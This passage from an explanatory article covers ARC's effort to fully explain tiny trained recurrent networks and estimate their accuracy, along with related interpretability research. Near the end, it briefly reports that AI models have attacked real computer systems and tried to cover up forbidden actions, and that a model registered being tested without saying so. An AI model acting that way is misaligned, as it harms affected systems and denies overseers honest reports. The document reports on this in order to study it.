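For any two numbers, the final state is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, so exactly one neuron is active unless the numbers are equal. The scores are $x_2 - x_1$ and $x_1 - x_2$, and the handmade network is always right.

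Rescaling the trained network's neurons turns its input weights into 1 and −1 without changing its answers. The other weights then have the same signs as in the handmade version, but different sizes. Let the first column of $W$ be $-\alpha$ and $\beta$, where $\alpha$ is at most 1 and $\beta$ at least 1. If $x_1$ is positive, the first neuron ends up active when $x_2 > \alpha x_1$ and the second when $x_2 < \beta x_1$. When only one of them is active, the answer is right. Both are active between the two thresholds, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are close in value. A negative $x_1$ gives three similar cases, so the network consists of six linear pieces.

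On each piece, the second score minus the first is

$$\Delta = a_1 x_1 - a_2 x_2$$

with positive coefficients. To judge close calls perfectly, the network would need $a_1 = a_2$ on the two pieces where both neurons are active. Training made them equal to within about 1 part in $2^{11}$, or 2,048. The line where the network switches its answer is therefore tilted very slightly away from the line $x_1 = x_2$, and the network is wrong on inputs in the thin wedges between them. For inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, the wedges contain a share of

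$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

of all inputs, which is very close to the measured error rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to come as close, while this estimate takes only a handful of operations.

The estimate leaves almost no surprise in the accuracy itself. The surprise comes from what ARC had to check along the way.

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of all 10 weights, and whether each of the 4 recurrent weights is larger than 1 in size | 14 |
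| Which coefficient is larger on each of 4 pieces | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients on the other 2 pieces, at 11 bits each | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

ARC judges 40 bits to be a plausible amount of optimisation, because training probably had to balance the coefficients in this way, but it has not measured the amount. The only firm upper limit is the size of the weights, which is 320 bits at 32 bits per weight, so the test for full understanding is less exact than the bit counts make it seem.

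### From 32 parameters to 432

With four neurons and three numbers, the network has 32 parameters and is 98.5 per cent accurate. It already has too many linear pieces for ARC to accept a piece-by-piece check as an explanation. ARC instead used approximate symmetries between the pieces to treat several at once. The resulting estimates are about as efficient as sampling, and ARC is less sure than before that it fully understands the network. The analysis also led to a handmade network that is 99.99 per cent accurate.

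The network with 432 parameters has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. Here ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable job, using the identity

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) = \max(a, b) - b$$

For $a = 5$ and $b = 3$, both sides equal 2. For $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, both equal 0. Rounding the weights of neurons 2 and 4, and leaving out their weak connections to other neurons, gives the updates

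$$n_2 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2 + n_4) \qquad\qquad n_4 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(x - n_2 - n_4)$$

Suppose $n_2 + n_4$ equals $M$, the largest number so far (or zero if none was positive). After the next number $x$, neuron 2 holds $M$, and by the identity neuron 4 holds $\max(x, M) - M$. Their sum is now $\max(x, M)$, so the two neurons together keep a running maximum.

Neurons 6 and 7 use this pair:

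$$n_6 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2 - x) \qquad\qquad n_7 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2 + n_4 - x)$$

| After reading | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum of 2 and 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

At the end, neuron 7 holds the overall maximum minus the latest number, 5 − 1 = 4. Neuron 6 holds the same difference, but its maximum leaves out the number before the latest, so its value is 3 − 1 = 2. Leaving out the 5 lowers the maximum to 3, so 5 is the largest number and 3 is the second largest. Neuron 1 combines these four neurons to leave out the number one step further back.

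ARC extended the idea into a handmade network that uses 22 neurons to compute all ten of these leave-one-out maxima and is right 99 per cent of the time. The trained network has only 16 neurons, so it cannot be a copy of this design, and ARC could not match most of its neurons to the handmade ones. The analysis covers five neurons. Most of the other 11 have so many substantial connections that no small group can be studied on its own. ARC also has not worked out how much error the rounding causes. Most importantly, the account of the five neurons does not yield a good estimate of the network's accuracy.

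Readers of the post have got somewhat further. One fitted a formula to the signals that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the previous state. The formula uses the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest occurred, and it accounts for most of the variation ($R^2 = 0.992$, though nearer 0.95 for some subsets). The reader had only a partial idea of how the weights produce this behaviour, and did not know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

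Martin Keane, another reader, found a possible answer to the question about position. The hidden state moves along a spiral over time, and the output weights convert its angle into scores for the ten positions. A shift about a quarter of the size depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second largest, and moves the answer from one number's position to the other's. Keane also found that ablating almost any neuron badly reduced accuracy. When he set all inputs except the largest two to zero, accuracy rose to 100 per cent, so the network's errors come from interference by the other eight numbers.

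This result makes the mechanism easier to study but also removes what an estimate of accuracy has to explain. Keane then combined the time steps into a single matrix for each of the 90 ordered pairs of positions. This is possible when one knows which neurons are active at each step. The matrices describe inputs with only two nonzero numbers. Keane was unsure whether this was the kind of explanation ARC had asked for. Nobody appears to have published an estimate for this network that matches sampling.

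### Why more steps make it harder

The piece-by-piece method fails because the number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with depth. Two ReLU units and a constant can compute $1 - 2|x|$, which has two linear pieces. This function folds the range from −1 to 1 in half and stretches it back to its original length. Applying it twice gives four pieces, and applying it ten times gives 1,024. A recurrent network could apply it repeatedly, using the same few weights at every step.

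The 432-parameter network applies ReLU 160 times in a run, 16 times at each of ten steps. That allows up to $2^{160}$ patterns of active and inactive neurons, although far fewer can occur. At 32 bits per weight, the network contains 13,824 bits. An explanation that added one bit of surprise for each linear piece would exceed this limit after 13,824 pieces, and checking so many pieces would also take longer than sampling.

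Describing what individual neurons do avoids counting pieces but introduces approximations. Neuron 1 takes input from four other neurons. If ARC's description of each is off by 0.05, the description of neuron 1 can be off by 0.2, before accounting for its own weights. These errors feed into other neurons at the next step. Because the network compares numbers that may be close together, small errors can change the answer.

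Sampling also takes very little compute for a network of this size. One run takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications, so a method that uses three million for its analysis should be compared with 1,000 samples, which have a typical error of 0.7 points.

### Estimates that beat sampling

ARC's researchers have beaten sampling by a wide margin in one setting, multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, plain stacks of fully connected layers) with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use the weights of one particular network to estimate its average output over normally distributed inputs.

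The simplest case is a single ReLU with a standard normal input. Its average output is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399, whereas an average over 1,000 samples would typically be off by 0.018. For a whole network, the method computes the cumulants of each layer's activations from those of the layer before. Cumulants include the means, the covariances, and higher-order quantities that measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. The effect of a weight matrix on cumulants is easy to compute exactly, but the effect of ReLU requires an approximation. In a wide random network, each unit adds up many weakly related inputs, so their sum stays close to normal and a few orders of cumulants are enough.

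With 256 units per layer, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient for four. With eight layers, they were less efficient than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. Wu and colleagues also proved, for polynomial activation functions but not for ReLU, that at any fixed depth a version of the method beats sampling once the network is wide enough and the required accuracy is high enough.

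The 432-parameter network lacks nearly everything that makes this work. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error shrinks roughly as

$$\left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^K$$

for $L$ hidden layers, $n$ units per layer and cumulants up to order $K$. With $K = 3$, four layers of 256 units give about 4 in a million, leaving out constant factors. Ten time steps of 16 units, treated as ten layers, give 0.24. The comparison is only a rough guide, because the conjecture assumes independent random weights in every layer, while a recurrent network uses the same weights at each step.

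Training adds another difficulty by creating neurons whose activity is nothing like a normal distribution. In ARC's simplified account, neuron 4 is positive only when the latest number is a new maximum. After ten random numbers, it is zero about nine times out of ten, and its value depends closely on neuron 2. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, they suspect because its guarantees hold only for random weights. For trained networks, they suggest dividing the weights into a structured part and a random part, which would probably require a record of how training produced the weights.

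### A labelling rule recovered from a convolutional network

A small convolutional network has proved easier to explain than ARC's 432-parameter network, although its last layer alone has almost that many weights. The researcher Stephen Casper invented a rule that sorts images of handwritten digits into two classes, and trained the network on it. He challenged others to work out both the rule and the mechanism from the network, without the labels. He gave one hint, an image of a 1, and said that the network was right on 95.58 per cent of test images.

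*Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* describes how two researchers solved one of the challenges, starting from the network's last hidden layer, which has 200 neurons. When they plotted the layer's activity along the two directions of greatest variation, the images formed a V. One arm contained images similar to the hint, a picture of a 1, and the other contained images similar to its negative, with dark and light swapped. Images near the corner belonged to class 0 and those further out to class 1. The researchers identified 48 neurons that detect the 1, 31 that detect its negative, and 121 that do nothing.

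Their rule multiplies each pixel of the image $x$ by the matching pixel of the hint $c$ minus a uniform grey, and adds up the results. Middling totals mean class 0, and high or low totals mean class 1. This agreed with the network's own answers on 96.2 per cent of images. According to *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper's real rule used the sum of the absolute differences between the pixels of the two images. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and the hint is purely black and white, the two measures are equivalent:

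$$\sum_i |x_i - c_i| = \sum_i c_i - 2\sum_i x_i\left(c_i - \tfrac12\right)$$

The researchers had therefore found essentially the right rule in a different form.

The researchers also tested the mechanism. Setting the detectors for the negative image to zero moved almost all images into class 1, because these neurons normally rest below zero. As expected, setting them to their minimum instead reduced accuracy to chance on images similar to the negative and barely changed it on images similar to the 1. Doing the same to the other group had the opposite effect. In the strictest test, causal scrubbing, they replaced the activity of all 200 neurons at once with activity from other images that should be equivalent if their account is correct. The network gave the same answer as before in 93 to 94 per cent of cases.

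Casper called the result a clear win for mechanistic interpretability, but the explanation is still incomplete by ARC's standard. It starts at the last hidden layer and does not derive the detectors from the convolutional weights. It also fails to predict around 6 per cent of the network's answers, which is more than the 4.4 per cent the network gets wrong, so it can explain little about why the network makes mistakes.

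### Complete or useful

AlgZoo appeared during a debate about whether complete explanations are worth pursuing. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on AI safety, using experiments to measure progress. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda cited Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognises when it is being tested as an influence.

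Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. For years it mainly aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

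A partial explanation can help with such questions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trained one language model to describe another model's activations in words, and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model had internally registered that it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers had to confirm the findings by other methods because the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not faithful descriptions. The Sokoban analysis was also incomplete, yet it led to a change that let the network solve larger levels.

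ARC's best counterargument is that an estimate from the weights could in principle reveal the risk of a rare failure before it happens. Testing a model on a million inputs will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million, and a tool that reads activations can detect the failure only when it happens. In random networks with four hidden layers, Wu and colleagues estimated probabilities of around 2 in a million to within 30 per cent, using about as much computation as 5,700 samples. ARC also argues that language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should first be able to understand the AlgZoo networks. This argument is persuasive for complete explanations, but it gives no reason to delay partial ones, which already work on large models.

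Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "understand". In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata, one of the original Circuits researchers, reports that 99 to 100 per cent of last-layer neurons in an improved version of InceptionV1 are easy to interpret. He calls it the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. He attributes most of the original's confusing later neurons to flaws in its architecture and to weak tools, not to superposition. He also withdraws the best-known example of superposition, the car feature that seemed to spread over dog detectors, because no later neuron reads that combination. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers can label the parts of a network much more easily than they had thought. But ARC could describe five neurons of its recurrent network with simple formulas and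 still could not estimate the network's accuracy, so clear labels alone would not meet its standard.

Meeting that standard might not satisfy people who want to understand networks either. ARC is looking for an algorithm that automatically produces estimates for networks of any size, and regards its analysis by hand as a warm-up. Such an algorithm could give the right number through a calculation too long for anyone to follow. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability.
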